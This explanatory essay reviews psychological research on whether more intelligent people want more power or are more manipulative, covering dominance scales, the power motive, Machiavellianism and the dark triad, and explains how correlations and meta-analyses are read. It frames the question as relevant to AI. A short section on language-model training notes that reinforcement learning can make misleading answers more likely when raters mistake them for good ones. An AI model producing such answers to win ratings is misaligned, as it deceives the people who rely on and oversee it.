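# Intelligence, dominance motivation and Machiavellianism: what human psychology finds, and what it can tell us about AI systems

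## What the studies measure and how to read their numbers

Psychologists have been comparing people's intelligence with their personalities for about a century. Some of that research bears on whether more intelligent people want more power over others, manipulate them more readily, or cooperate with them less. The same question now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence. Some AI researchers hold that intelligence has nothing to do with wanting to dominate, and they cite human beings as evidence. Others expect very capable AI systems to seek power, whatever is true of intelligent people. We need to understand the human findings before applying them to machines, and they are easy to misread. Researchers use the word "dominance" for several different things, and most of the correlations are so small that interpreting them takes some arithmetic.

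### General mental ability

People who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than not to be better than average at continuing a number series or mentally rotating a shape. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904. General mental ability, or "intelligence" in everyday language, is what these tests measure in common. It includes reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. In *Of Anchors & Sails*, a book that pools research on ability and personality, Stanek and Ones (2023) estimate that general mental ability accounts for about half of the common variance in broad sets of tests. The rest comes from narrower abilities such as memory, processing speed and acquired knowledge.

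Ability tests have right and wrong answers, and test-takers are supposed to do their best. On most personality tests, people rate how well statements describe them, and there are no right answers. Kyllonen and Kell (2018), in *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability*, argue that the distinction is less clear in practice, because personality affects how people perform on ability tests and ability affects how they respond to personality items. For instance, a bored test-taker can look less able than he is.

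### Wanting power, exploiting people, being good at it, and having it

A personality trait is a lasting tendency to act, feel, want or think in certain ways across situations. Two of this report's subjects, wanting power over others and being ready to exploit them, are traits in this sense. A person can easily have one without the other. For example, a head teacher may love running a school and never deceive anyone, and a swindler may not want to be in charge of anything.

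Skill at exploiting people is different from willingness to do it. Many people would be willing to talk a stranger out of his savings but would fail if they tried. Having power is different from both, because people reach powerful positions for many reasons, including competence and luck. Researchers measure power by rank, office or the number of people someone supervises.

These distinctions matter because intelligence could be related to each of the four in a different way. If it made people more persuasive but had no effect on how much they wanted power, intelligent people would still reach the top of organizations more often than chance predicts, and an observer could easily conclude that they had wanted power more. Some measures make this mistake hard to avoid because they combine motivation with ability. In *Personality Construct Definitions*, an appendix to their book, Stanek and Ones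 (2023) describe self-monitoring as both the willingness and the ability to control how one appears in public, so a correlation between self-monitoring and intelligence could come from either the willingness or the ability.

### Measures of the wish for power

As a personality trait, dominance is the tendency to take charge of and direct others. High scorers are forceful and self-assured, and would rather lead than follow. One common measure, the dominance scale of the Personality Research Form, consists of 16 true-or-false statements. In the examples given in *The interplay between social dominance and decision-making under expected and unexpected uncertainty*, a person scores a point for feeling confident when directing others, for trying to control others before they can control him, and for denying that he would make a poor military officer. These statements describe rather different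 attitudes, so someone who likes leading a team can score fairly high without particularly wanting to control others.

The power motive is the desire to have an effect on other people. Psychologists measure it in two ways, one of which uses questionnaires to measure the explicit power motive. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* used the same 16 dominance statements for this in two of its studies, so the labels "explicit power motive" and "dominance" overlap.

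The implicit version uses the picture-story exercise, in which participants look at ambiguous pictures of people, such as a ship's captain with a passenger or two women in a laboratory, and write a short story about each. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* describes a procedure in which participants saw six pictures for ten seconds each and had two to four minutes per story. Trained coders count the passages in which a character controls, persuades or impresses somebody, gives unsolicited advice, or otherwise has a strong effect on another person. According to *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* (Denzinger and Brandstätter, 2018), researchers developed such coding rules by arousing a motive in one group of participants but not in another, then keeping the themes that were more frequent in the aroused group's stories. The scores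 still change with circumstances, and a long excerpt from *The Godfather Part II* is enough to raise them.

Implicit and explicit scores for the power motive do not correlate with each other, so we can infer little about one from a finding about the other. A high implicit score also does not mean that a person is hostile. Oxford, Tiedtke and colleagues (2017), in *Endocrine and aggressive responses to competition are moderated by contest outcome*, had 326 people compete in a rigged ten-round contest and choose how loud a blast of noise their opponent would hear after losing a round. The implicit power motive was not directly associated with the volume they chose.

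In research on social rank, "dominance" has the narrower meaning of getting one's way by force or intimidation. Its counterpart is prestige, the rank that others freely grant because they value a person's skill or knowledge. Questionnaires can measure the wish for either. *Assessing 16 Fundamental Motives With Fewer Than 50 Items* describes the dominance items in one such questionnaire as being about aggressive behavior meant to bend others to one's will.

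*Dominance and Prestige Motivations to Lead in Adolescence* found that wanting to lead for dominance correlated with egocentric and domineering traits (.38, on a scale from -1 to 1). Wanting to lead for prestige correlated with concern for others (.27).

Social dominance orientation is a preference for some groups ranking above others. A typical questionnaire item states that certain groups of people are simply inferior. A person can hold that view without wanting to rule anyone, so social dominance orientation is different from dominance motivation.

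### Machiavellianism and the other dark traits

Machiavellianism is a cynical, calculating readiness to manipulate others for gain. The standard questionnaire, the Mach-IV, dates from 1970. *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items* (Miller, Nicols and Konopaske, 2019) found it still in wide use despite its dated language. The statements reprinted in McGraw Hill's *Self-Assessment 10.6* include the claims that one should hide one's real reasons unless revealing them is useful, and that the best way to handle people is to flatter them with what they want to hear. Half of the 20 items express the opposite attitude, such as that one should act only when sure the action is moral. Respondents rate each item on a seven-point scale, and totals run from 40 to 160. The total measures attitudes and does not show whether the respondent is good at manipulation.

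Psychologists often study Machiavellianism together with narcissism (self-importance, entitlement and a need for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness combined with poor impulse control), and call the three the dark triad. Jones and Paulhus's *Introducing the Short Dark Triad (SD3)* presents a 27-item questionnaire with nine items for each trait. Some of the items would also fit measures of other traits. One psychopathy item is about being willing to say anything to get what one wants, which would fit just as well under Machiavellianism. One narcissism item is about being seen as a natural leader, and other researchers have used a nearly identical statement to measure the power motive.

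This overlap led Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig (2019), in *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality*, to measure what the dark traits share. They call it the dark factor, or D, and define it as the tendency to pursue one's own gain in ways that harm others, together with beliefs that justify doing so, such as the belief that the victims deserve it. They modelled D on general mental ability, with dark traits in place of cognitive tests. From 184 items on 12 dark traits, they selected sets of 70, 35 and 16 items, using answers from more than 165,000 people. In the 70-item version, the Machiavellianism items had nothing left in common once the researchers accounted for D. A correlation between intelligence and Machiavellianism may therefore be largely a correlation between intelligence and D.

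### Honesty, and choices with something at stake

Other measures cover the opposite tendency, prosociality, meaning behavior or concern that benefits others. Agreeableness, one of the five broad traits in the most common model of personality, covers compassion, politeness, trust and a preference for cooperation over competition. A rival model with six traits adds Honesty-Humility, which includes sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. A person high in this trait would, for instance, refuse to flatter the boss for a raise even if it would work.

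Because people can describe themselves as kinder than they are, researchers also watch what they do with money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. In the trust game, one player sends money, the experimenter multiplies it, and the recipient decides how much to send back. In a public goods game, players pay into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally. Everyone gains if all pay, but each player gains most by letting the others pay. The prisoner's dilemma has the same structure, with two players who each choose either to cooperate or to defect.

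Only some of these games measure kindness. People who give money away in a one-round dictator game get nothing in return. When the same two people play a prisoner's dilemma many times, cooperation can be the most profitable strategy, so a clever, selfish player may cooperate for that reason alone.

Dishonesty is harder to observe, since most tests are designed so that no one can catch the individual liar. Moshagen and colleagues had participants toss a coin twice in private. Those who reported two heads could skip some tedious letter-counting tasks, and everyone received full pay. Two heads come up a quarter of the time, so if more than 25% report them, some people in the group have lied. If 40 out of 100 people reported two heads, for example, about 25 would have tossed them and the other 15 would have lied. That is one in five of the 75 people who didn't toss two heads.

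The estimated correlation between D and cheating on this task was .34. In another sample, people split points worth real money with a stranger, and D correlated at -.43 with how generous they were. Self-descriptions therefore predict behavior imperfectly, but people who describe themselves as ruthless do tend to act more ruthlessly when they stand to gain.

### Reading a correlation

A correlation, written r, expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together. At 0 there is no linear relation between them, and at 1 or -1 you can calculate either score exactly from the other. A correlation does not show which of the two causes the other, or whether something else causes both.

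To turn r into a prediction, we can measure both ability and the trait in standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation is the usual unit for how widely scores spread around their average, and on an IQ scale it is 15 points. A person's expected trait score is r times their ability score. For example, someone with an IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above average in ability and outscores about 98% of the population. If r is .11, their expected trait score is 2 × .11 = 0.22 standard deviations above average. If the trait were men's height, that would be about a centimeter and a half. This is only the average for people with an IQ of 130. They would vary in the trait nearly as much as everyone else does, and about 41% of them would still be below the population average.

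Another way to read the number is to pick two people at random and ask how often the brighter one also scores higher on the trait. If both measures follow the usual bell-shaped distribution, the chance is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the arcsine in radians. At r = 0 this gives 50%, a coin toss. At r = .11 it gives about 53.5%.

| Correlation (r) | Expected trait score at IQ 130, in standard deviations | Share of people at IQ 130 who are above average in the trait | Chance that the brighter of two people scores higher on the trait |
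|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 0.10 | 54% | 51.6% |
| .11 | 0.22 | 59% | 53.5% |
| .20 | 0.40 | 66% | 56.4% |
| .30 | 0.60 | 74% | 59.7% |

Stanek and Ones adopt benchmarks under which a correlation of .05 is very small, .10 is small, .20 is medium and .30 is large. These labels are relative to behavioral science, where most outcomes have many causes. Even a small correlation can add up over many people or many occasions, but it is a poor basis for guessing what any one person is like.

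In a single study of 80 people, chance typically moves r by about .11 in either direction, which is as large as the effect in the example. To reduce this error, a meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate, usually giving larger samples more weight. Stanek and Ones ran 3,543 meta-analyses, one for each pairing of an ability with a personality trait that their data allowed. They used 60,690 correlations from 1,325 studies, with millions of participants from more than 50 countries, though two thirds of the correlations are from the United States.

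Meta-analysts often report a corrected correlation, ρ (rho), next to the observed one. Every test contains some random error, and random error pulls correlations toward zero. The standard correction is

ρ = r / √(reliability of the ability test × reliability of the trait measure)

where a reliability of 1 would mean a test free of random error. In *Machiavellianism and Adult Attachment in General Interpersonal Relationships and Close Relationships*, the Mach-IV had a reliability of .73. Pair it with an ability test at .90, and an observed correlation of .10 becomes a corrected one of about .12. The corrected figure is an estimate of how the traits themselves are related. The observed one is closer to what somebody holding two actual test scores could predict. Stanek and Ones made no correction for range restriction, the change in a correlation when a sample covers only part of the population's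 spread, because too few studies reported the necessary figures.

An average can also hide differences between studies. The 80% credibility interval is the range in which 80% of true correlations across settings are estimated to lie. If ρ averages .11 and the true values have a standard deviation of .10, the interval runs from about -.02 to .24, so the relation may be absent or slightly reversed in some settings. A confidence interval instead shows how precisely the average has been estimated. With enough data it becomes very narrow, but the credibility interval stays wide if the true correlations differ widely across settings.

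### How a language model is made

The AI systems that people now describe with these concepts are mostly language models, whose dispositions arise differently from human ones. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers used to calculate which words are likely to come next in a text. Developers start with random numbers and run the network over an enormous body of mostly human writing. At each point in the text, the network predicts the next word (or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the numbers to make the one that actually followed more probable.

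Human writing features liars and tyrants as well as nurses and saints, and a network that predicts it well can continue a text as any of them would. At this stage the network has no fixed character. Developers then usually train it further on examples of the answers they want an assistant to give.

Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces outputs, and each receives a score, which can come from human raters, from another model trained to predict or make such ratings, or from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests. The training program then adjusts the network to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If a rater mistakes a misleading answer for a good one, training makes misleading answers of that kind more likely, even though nobody intended it.

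## Whether more intelligent people want more power

More intelligent people score slightly higher than others on questionnaires about taking charge, but these questionnaires cover only part of what we usually mean by wanting power. The results differ when researchers ask about ambition, or about whether some groups should rank above others. Researchers have collected a great deal of data on taking charge and very little on some of the alternatives.

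### How Stanek and Ones built their database

Most of the useful numbers come from *Of Anchors & Sails*, a meta-analysis of intelligence and personality by Stanek and Ones. It covers about two million people and nearly five times as many studies as the largest previous meta-analysis, which covered 272 studies and about 163,000 people.

Stanek and Ones used both published and unpublished correlations. Many psychologists measure intelligence and personality for some unrelated purpose and never report how the two are related. In such cases Stanek and Ones asked for the correlation, or obtained the raw data and calculated it themselves. Publicly available raw data supplied 41% of their correlations, journal articles 29% and dissertations 13%. Striking results are easier to publish, so a psychologist who finds no link between IQ and dominance may leave the figure out of her article. A meta-analysis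 of published figures alone would then overestimate the link.

The participants are also more varied than in most psychological research, which relies heavily on students. Students account for 30% of the correlations, community samples for 36%, and job applicants, employees and members of the military for almost a quarter.

Psychologists have written a great many personality scales, often with different names for similar things, so Stanek and Ones had to use judgment in assigning each scale to one of 79 traits and each cognitive test to one of 97 abilities. Their figure for "dominance" is therefore an average over many questionnaires. Sorting the scales differently would have produced somewhat different figures.

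### Dominance

In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) report a corrected correlation of .11 between general mental ability and dominance, based on 159 samples with 418,630 people. About 85% of those people came from a single sample, Project Talent, a 1960 survey of American high school students. When samples are weighted by size, one this big mostly determines the result.

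In *Intelligence-Personality Relations Excluding Project Talent*, Stanek and Ones (2023) therefore repeated the analyses without the Project Talent survey. In the remaining 158 samples, which contain 64,083 people, the corrected correlation between intelligence and dominance falls only to .10, so it does not depend entirely on that survey. Correlations with some other traits fall much more. The correlation between intelligence and sociability, for instance, drops from .10 to -.01, so it depended entirely on Project Talent.

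Removing Project Talent does widen the estimated spread of correlations. With it, the 80% credibility interval runs from .06 to .16, which suggests that the correlation is positive nearly everywhere. Without it, the interval runs from -.03 to .24. The narrower interval is mainly due to Project Talent's huge sample, which largely determines the average and so falls almost exactly on it. This makes the results look more uniform than they are, so the wider interval is a better guide to what a new study would find. If the true correlations follow a bell curve with an average of .10 and a standard deviation of .10, the correlation is zero or below in about one setting in six.

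With a correlation of .10, knowing one trait barely helps predict the other for most individuals. People two standard deviations above average in dominance have an expected IQ of 103. The correlation makes more difference at the extremes. In the whole population, about 23 people in 1,000 score more than two standard deviations above average in dominance, compared with about 35 in 1,000 among people with an IQ of 130, again assuming bell curves. Someone who studied only very dominant people might therefore notice that very intelligent people were overrepresented, even though nearly all very intelligent people fall outside that group.

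People with high dominance scores do not necessarily want power. One statement in the Personality Research Form, for example, is about feeling confident when directing others. An intelligent person may agree with it because she has directed others successfully, and her dominance score would rise whether or not she cared about being in charge.

Self-esteem could plausibly explain some of the link between intelligence and dominance, but probably not all of it. Its corrected correlation with general mental ability is .15 when Project Talent is excluded. If intelligence affected dominance only by making people more confident, the correlation between intelligence and dominance would equal .15 times the correlation between self-esteem and dominance. To produce a correlation of .10, self-esteem and dominance would have to correlate at about .67, which is very high for two different traits.

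Among the narrower abilities, dominance correlates more strongly with fluency than with reasoning. Its correlation is only .06 with fluid ability, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and .03 with induction, the ability to find the rule behind a set of examples. *Of Anchors & Sails* gives .16 for ideational fluency, the ability to come up with many ideas quickly, and .14 for word fluency, the ability to produce many words that meet some condition, such as starting with a given letter. Correlations are similar for several kinds of knowledge, including knowledge of the arts and humanities (.16) and of business (.12).

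So people who like to take charge differ from others more in how readily they produce words and ideas than in how well they reason. One explanation is that quick talkers find it easier to lead a group, get good results from doing so, and come to enjoy it. Another is that dominant people are less inhibited during the test. Fluency tests reward people who keep producing answers without worrying whether they are silly, and a forceful person may do that more readily than an equally able shy one. This would be an example of Kyllonen and Kell's argument that personality affects ability scores. The correlations fit both explanations.

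### Assertiveness, ambition and competitiveness

Stanek and Ones expected intelligence to correlate positively with the more forceful parts of extraversion: dominance, assertiveness and activity (being energetic and liking to stay busy). They thought these traits help people achieve status and other goals, and work together with cognitive ability. The results fit that expectation for dominance and activity, but not for assertiveness.

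| Trait | Correlation with general mental ability (ρ) | 80% credibility interval | Samples | People | Correlation with fluid ability (ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | .10 | -.03 to .24 | 158 | 64,083 | .06 |
| Assertiveness | -.03 | -.18 to .12 | 11 | 2,061 | .00 |
| Ambition | .06 | -.16 to .29 | 78 | 46,473 | -.04 |
| Type A | .03 | -.15 to .20 | 7 | 3,117 | no data |
| Achievement | .04 | -.10 to .18 | 132 | 69,656 | -.02 |

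*Corrected correlations from Stanek and Ones, without Project Talent.*

Assertiveness covers taking the initiative, persuading others and getting them to act. Stanek and Ones describe it as the overlap of activity and dominance. Its correlation of -.03 with general mental ability is puzzling, because activity and dominance each correlate positively with that ability. The sample is small, but sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because the 90% confidence interval runs from -.10 to .05 for assertiveness and from .09 to .12 for dominance. The correlation between assertiveness and fluid ability, based on 41,668 people, is zero.

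This is probably because the questionnaires differ in content, although the table doesn't show which items are responsible. Assertiveness does resemble dominance in that it correlates with fluency, at .15 for word fluency and .16 for associational fluency, the ability to produce words related in meaning to a given word. The correlation with fluency remains even where the correlation with general mental ability disappears.

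Ambition is closer to what many people mean by hunger for power. Highly ambitious people in this sense take the initiative, pursue their goals with determination, enjoy competition and try to do better than others. The definition also includes "prosocial interpersonal dominance", which excludes tyrannical behaviour. The average correlation with general mental ability is .06, about half that for dominance, and it varies more than any other in the table. The true correlation may range from -.16 in some settings to .29 in others. The average correlation with fluid ability is slightly negative.

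A range that wide suggests that the average combines results from different situations or questionnaires. Ambition could easily mean something different to a job applicant, who has a reason to appear driven, than to a schoolchild. We can therefore learn little about any particular setting from Stanek and Ones's average for all settings.

Type A personality, which combines competitiveness, aggression, impatience and ambition, has almost no relation to intelligence, though only seven samples measured both. Achievement, meaning high aspirations and hard work toward goals, is also nearly unrelated to intelligence, and the data on it are plentiful. On these figures, more intelligent people are hardly more driven than others, and their slightly higher dominance scores do not reflect a general desire to win.

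### Motivation to lead

A questionnaire about leading should get closer to the wish itself. Chan and Drasgow (2001), in *Toward a theory of individual differences and leadership*, introduced a measure called the motivation to lead, which concerns a person's decisions to take on leadership roles and the effort he puts into them. Using three samples from different occupations and cultures, they found that people have three separate kinds of motivation:

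- Affective-identity motivation is enjoying leadership and seeing oneself as a leader. A student who volunteers to chair every committee because she likes running things would score high.
- Social-normative motivation is a sense of duty. An officer may dislike giving orders and still believe that he ought to accept a command when offered one.
- Noncalculative motivation is being willing to lead without weighing up what one will get out of it. Low scorers want to know about the salary and privileges first.

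Only the first is a wish to lead for its own sake. Someone who seeks office for its perks would score low on the third, so a high total on all three would be a poor sign of wanting power.

Chan and Drasgow also found that motivation to lead helped predict two behavioral measures of leadership potential, even after accounting for general cognitive ability, personality, values and attitudes. Two people with the same test scores can therefore differ in how much they want to lead, and this difference helps predict what they do. The motivation is therefore not simply a by-product of ability, though the two could still have a modest positive or negative correlation, or none.

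Badura, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation to lead*, pooled 1,154 results from 100 studies. They recommend treating the three kinds of motivation to lead as separate motives, because the three were only modestly correlated and had different predictors. All three were generally associated with emerging as a leader and performing well in the role.

Badura and colleagues then tested a model in which lasting characteristics and experience affect the motivation to lead, which in turn affects who becomes a leader and how well they lead. The model included cognitive ability, gender, the five broad personality traits, past leadership experience and confidence in one's own leadership. The three motivations to lead explained part of the connection between these factors and leadership.

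The finding concerns a whole set of characteristics, and a partial explanation for the set may depend much more on extraversion or confidence than on ability. It therefore does not show that intelligent people become leaders because they want to. Ability could also strengthen one motivation to lead and weaken another. An intelligent person might enjoy leading more than average but also be quicker to calculate whether the job is worth the trouble. Two such effects would cancel out in a single score for motivation to lead.

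Some questionnaires that seem to measure the wish to lead actually measure how closely people resemble successful managers. Stanek and Ones report a corrected correlation of .27 between general mental ability and "managerial potential", nearly three times the figure for dominance. Test makers usually build these scales by keeping whichever items distinguish good managers from other people, regardless of what the items are about. If good managers tend to be intelligent, some of those items will be ones that intelligent people answer differently from others. The scale will then correlate with intelligence even if intelligent people want to manage no more than anyone else does.

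### The power motive

Questionnaires capture only the wishes that people recognize in themselves and are willing to admit, which is the main reason for measuring the power motive through stories. If intelligent people wanted power but were shrewd enough not to say so, the picture-story exercise might reveal it where a questionnaire would not.

Scores on the exercise also depend on writing ability, because the score is a count of passages about power and participants have little time to write each story. Suppose two people each include one such passage for every 40 words, but one writes 80 words per story and the other writes 120. Over six stories, the first person scores 12 and the second scores 18, although power is equally prominent in their writing.

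People with high verbal ability will often write longer stories. If story length correlated at .5 with the power score and at .3 with verbal ability, and nothing else connected verbal ability to the power score, those two would still correlate at .5 × .3 = .15. These figures are invented but not extreme, and the resulting correlation is larger than the real one between intelligence and dominance. A raw correlation between intelligence and implicit power scores is therefore almost impossible to interpret.

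Researchers can correct for this by counting passages per 1,000 words, or by statistically removing whatever story length predicts. This helps, but fluent writers may also write differently, and a character who persuades or impresses somebody takes more skill to invent than one who stands on a deck looking at the sea. Correcting for length leaves that advantage in place. It can also remove too much, because Stanek and Ones's results for fluency suggest that dominant people produce words more readily, so some of the motive may be removed along with the fluency.

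There are few direct correlations between intelligence and the implicit power motive. Stanek and Ones's database of 79 traits does not include it, so they have no estimate comparable to the one for dominance. We also can't infer the answer from questionnaires, because implicit and explicit power scores are unrelated, and so the correlation of intelligence with one places almost no limit on its correlation with the other. If intelligence correlates with the explicit score at .10, its correlation with the implicit score could be anywhere between about -.99 and .99. Values near either extreme are wildly implausible on other grounds, but a small negative correlation is as consistent with the dominance findings as a small positive one.

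The implicit scores are also unstable. Their short-term swings are unrelated to lasting differences between people, so they make any measured correlation weaker than the true one. A study that found no link could therefore have missed a weak one.

The evidence is better for the explicit power motive, which researchers often measure with dominance scales. The estimate of .10 for dominance is therefore also the best available estimate for this motive, though it is not a second, independent piece of evidence.

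### Social dominance orientation

The clearest negative correlations come from research on political attitudes. Onraet and colleagues (2015) pooled studies of cognitive ability and right-wing attitudes and found an average correlation of -.20, meaning that more intelligent people were less likely to hold such attitudes. This is a medium-sized effect by Stanek and Ones's benchmarks, and about twice as large as the effect for dominance.

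That average covers a broad range of attitudes, and social dominance orientation is only one of them. The correlations were strongest for authoritarianism, which involves submission to established authorities, and for ethnocentrism, the belief that one's own group is better than others. So -.20 probably overstates the relation between intelligence and social dominance orientation.

Stanek and Ones have no category for social dominance orientation, but two of their traits are close to its opposite. Tolerance, defined as broad-mindedness and freedom from prejudice, has a corrected correlation of .22 with general mental ability, and readiness to question traditional values and authority has one of .19. Both correlations fit with Onraet and colleagues' findings but vary a lot between settings. The credibility interval for tolerance runs from -.02 to .47.

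The type of test also seems to matter. Tolerance correlates at -.10 with fluid ability in 43 samples with about 42,000 people. If reasoning ability by itself made people more tolerant, this correlation should be positive. This makes it more likely that education or acquired knowledge explains much of the positive result, though the studies also differ in their participants and questionnaires.

Even a firmly established negative correlation between intelligence and social dominance orientation would not show that intelligent people want less power, because someone can approve of a hierarchy while expecting to be near the bottom of it. A butler who sincerely believes that aristocrats are born to rule, but has no wish to give anyone orders, would score high on social dominance orientation and low on trait dominance. The reverse would be true of a revolutionary who believes that all groups are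 equal and is determined to lead the movement for equality.

The two measures can therefore relate to intelligence in opposite ways. More intelligent people may be slightly keener than average to take charge, but less inclined to think that some kinds of people belong beneath others. Anyone who cites only the second finding as evidence that intelligence makes people less domineering is confusing two different things that are both called "dominance".

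### Wanting command and wanting independence

Intelligence is somewhat more consistently related to wanting others to have less power over oneself than to wanting power over others. Stanek and Ones use the label "independent of conventions and others" for people who want to be free, self-sufficient and autonomous. This trait correlates at .13 with general mental ability, across 21 samples with 15,450 people. The 80% credibility interval runs from .05 to .22 and, unlike the intervals for dominance and ambition, excludes zero. The trait correlates at .10 with fluid ability.

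The difference in the averages is small, and the two traits may well overlap. A person who hates taking orders has a reason to seek the top job, where nobody would give them orders, but they could also find independence in freelance work, such as translation. If some of intelligent people's apparent desire for power is really a dislike of taking orders, their behavior will depend on what other ways they have to be independent.

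The average correlation between intelligence and trait dominance is small but precisely estimated, and it remains when the sample that contributed most of the data is removed. The claim that intelligence is unrelated to wanting power is therefore too strong, but the claim that intelligent people are power-hungry has much less support. Intelligence is only faintly related to ambition, and hardly at all to the competitive, aggressive Type A pattern. Its relation to the implicit power motive has barely been studied.

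A typical dominance scale gives points both to people who want to lead through force and to people who want to lead through earned respect, so a correlation of .10 between intelligence and dominance could come entirely from the second group. If we know only that someone is highly intelligent, we can guess that she is slightly more willing than average to run a meeting, but the correlations give us no good basis for guessing whether she would like to intimidate people.

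## Whether more intelligent people are more manipulative, narcissistic or callous

On questionnaires, more intelligent people score about the same as everyone else on manipulativeness and narcissism, and very slightly lower on psychopathy, mainly on the parts that concern impulsiveness and crime. People who are good at abstract reasoning may be a little more Machiavellian than others, but few studies have tested this and their results are hard to reconcile with larger bodies of data.

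### Two opposite predictions

The idea of the evil genius is older than the research on it. In *The Mask of Sanity* (1941), the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley set out the first formal criteria for psychopathy. *Psychopathy, intelligence and emotional responding in a non-forensic sample* quotes his view that the psychopath is "usually more clever than the average person". Cleckley was describing individual cases, and a doctor is likely to remember a brilliant psychopath. Novels and films have kept the idea popular, with Hannibal Lecter as the usual example.

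O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues (2013), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection*, tested the "evil genius" hypothesis against its opposite. The hypothesis holds that intelligence makes exploiting others more rewarding. Exploitation is risky because victims retaliate, partners leave and employers find out, but a clever person can keep his story straight and talk his way out of trouble, so he faces fewer consequences. If people tend to adopt whatever works for them, intelligence should correlate positively with Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy.

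The "compensatory" hypothesis holds that people exploit others because they cannot succeed in more respectable ways. It therefore predicts negative correlations between intelligence and traits such as manipulativeness. For example, an employee who is too slow to earn a promotion by doing the job well may flatter the boss or blame a colleague instead.

Both arguments depend on how much people gain by exploiting others compared with the alternatives. A more intelligent accountant is better at hiding a theft, but he also earns a better salary and has more to lose if someone notices. Both effects could be real and roughly cancel out, so a correlation near zero would mean only that neither is much stronger than the other.

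### Machiavellianism and narcissism

O'Boyle and colleagues collected 48 samples of 10,313 people in total, nearly all from the United States or Canada. They excluded prisoners, psychiatric patients and young children, because psychologists had devised the dark triad to describe people outside clinics. The average correlations between general mental ability and the three dark triad traits ranged from -.05 to .03, and none differed reliably from zero. Even at -.05, the more intelligent of two randomly chosen people would score higher on the trait about 48% of the time.

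Correlations in the individual samples varied around these averages, with 35 of the 48 between -.10 and .10. The average sample had about 215 people. If every sample were that size and every true correlation were zero, about seven of the 48 would fall outside those limits by chance, but 13 did. Results vary more in small samples than in large ones, which accounts for some of the excess, but O'Boyle and colleagues' tests also found more variation than chance should produce.

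Some of the variation in the results for Machiavellianism depended on who took part. Its correlation with intelligence was .079 among students and -.043 among other people. A student two standard deviations above the student average in intelligence would be expected to score 0.16 standard deviations above that group's average in Machiavellianism, while a non-student equally far above other non-students in intelligence would be expected to score about 0.09 below their average.

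If this difference is real, it may be because 19-year-olds interpret the questionnaire differently. A bright student who has never flattered anyone might still agree that flattery is the best way to handle people, because agreeing sounds worldly. But O'Boyle and colleagues warn that such comparisons rest on few studies. They tested four possible influences on each of the three traits, and with that many tests, one or two can easily look important by chance.

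Michels (2022), in *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, considered this meta-analysis too small and some of the questionnaires in it poorly validated. He included only studies in which both the ability test and the personality test had a reliability of at least .60. The results were much the same:

- Machiavellianism correlated with intelligence at .024, in 15 samples with 1,901 people (95% confidence interval -.02 to .07).
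- Narcissism correlated with intelligence at .025, in 13 samples with 2,634 people (-.01 to .06).

Michels took some of his studies from O'Boyle and colleagues' list, so his data are only partly new. He also thought there were too few studies of these two traits to generalize beyond them. Stanek and Ones, who searched more widely, report corrected correlations of .01 for Machiavellianism and .03 for narcissism. Their database has a separate category for scales of *not* being manipulative, which correlates at -.02 with general mental ability in 46 samples with 14,658 people. By that measure, more intelligent people are slightly more manipulative, but the difference is too small to matter.

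Cunning people might lie on the questionnaires. O'Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that people may distort their answers to questions about Machiavellianism and psychopathy, and they recommend asking acquaintances to rate them instead. If clever manipulators hid their attitudes better than dull ones, the true correlation with intelligence would be higher than the measured one. A student filling in an anonymous form has little reason to hide his cynicism, but someone applying to join the police has more, and a few of O'Boyle and colleagues' studies were about selecting police officers. The concern is therefore reasonable, but nobody has shown that lying conceals a large correlation.

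Michels cites research in which narcissists overstated their intelligence more than other people did and credited it for their successes, although their IQ scores were ordinary. Anyone who judged narcissists by how they present themselves would therefore overestimate their intelligence.

Some studies do find that intelligent people are less narcissistic. *Is IQ related to "dark triad" traits, like machiavellianism, narcissism, and sadism?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) found a correlation of -.20 between IQ and narcissism among 701 people. The correlation was -.24 for sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain or humiliation, and -.02 for Machiavellianism. Chance typically moves a correlation by only about .04 in a sample that size, so it is unlikely to explain the results for narcissism and sadism. Erceg and colleagues say they don't know why their results differ from those of the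 meta-analyses.

Narcissism questionnaires may differ in how much they ask about contempt for other people. Stanek and Ones report a separate trait, "grandiosity and intimidation", that correlates at -.11 with general mental ability in eight samples with 4,245 people, while narcissism as a whole correlates at .03. *Highly intelligent grandiose narcissists are less prone to narcissistic rivalry* (Hedrih, 2023) describes an Australian study that separated narcissistic admiration, which is about winning praise, from narcissistic rivalry, which is about putting others down. Admiration was much less strongly linked to rivalry among people with IQs above about 115 or 120. A questionnaire full of hostile statements could therefore correlate negatively with IQ even if one about self-confidence did not.

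### Psychopathy and antisocial behavior

Of the three dark traits, only psychopathy has an average correlation with intelligence that differs reliably from zero. Michels estimates it at -.075 (95% confidence interval -.10 to -.05), from 152 samples with 34,253 people. The pooled raw data from seven studies, however, gave a much stronger negative correlation. A correlation of -.075 means that someone with an IQ of 130 is expected to score 0.15 standard deviations below average on psychopathy.

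Researchers who study prisoners usually measure psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist. A trained rater interviews the person, reads the available records and gives a score from 0 to 40. The checklist covers four groups of characteristics:

- **Interpersonal:** superficial charm, an inflated sense of importance, lying and manipulation.
- **Affective:** callousness, with little remorse or empathy.
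- **Lifestyle:** impulsiveness, thrill-seeking and a lack of long-term plans.
- **Antisocial:** early behavior problems and crime.

Two prisoners can have similar total psychopathy scores even if one is a smooth-talking fraudster who plans carefully and the other has been getting into fights and stealing cars since he was twelve. Michels found that the lifestyle and antisocial characteristics, which researchers together call Factor 2, correlated negatively with intelligence, but the interpersonal characteristics were unrelated to it.

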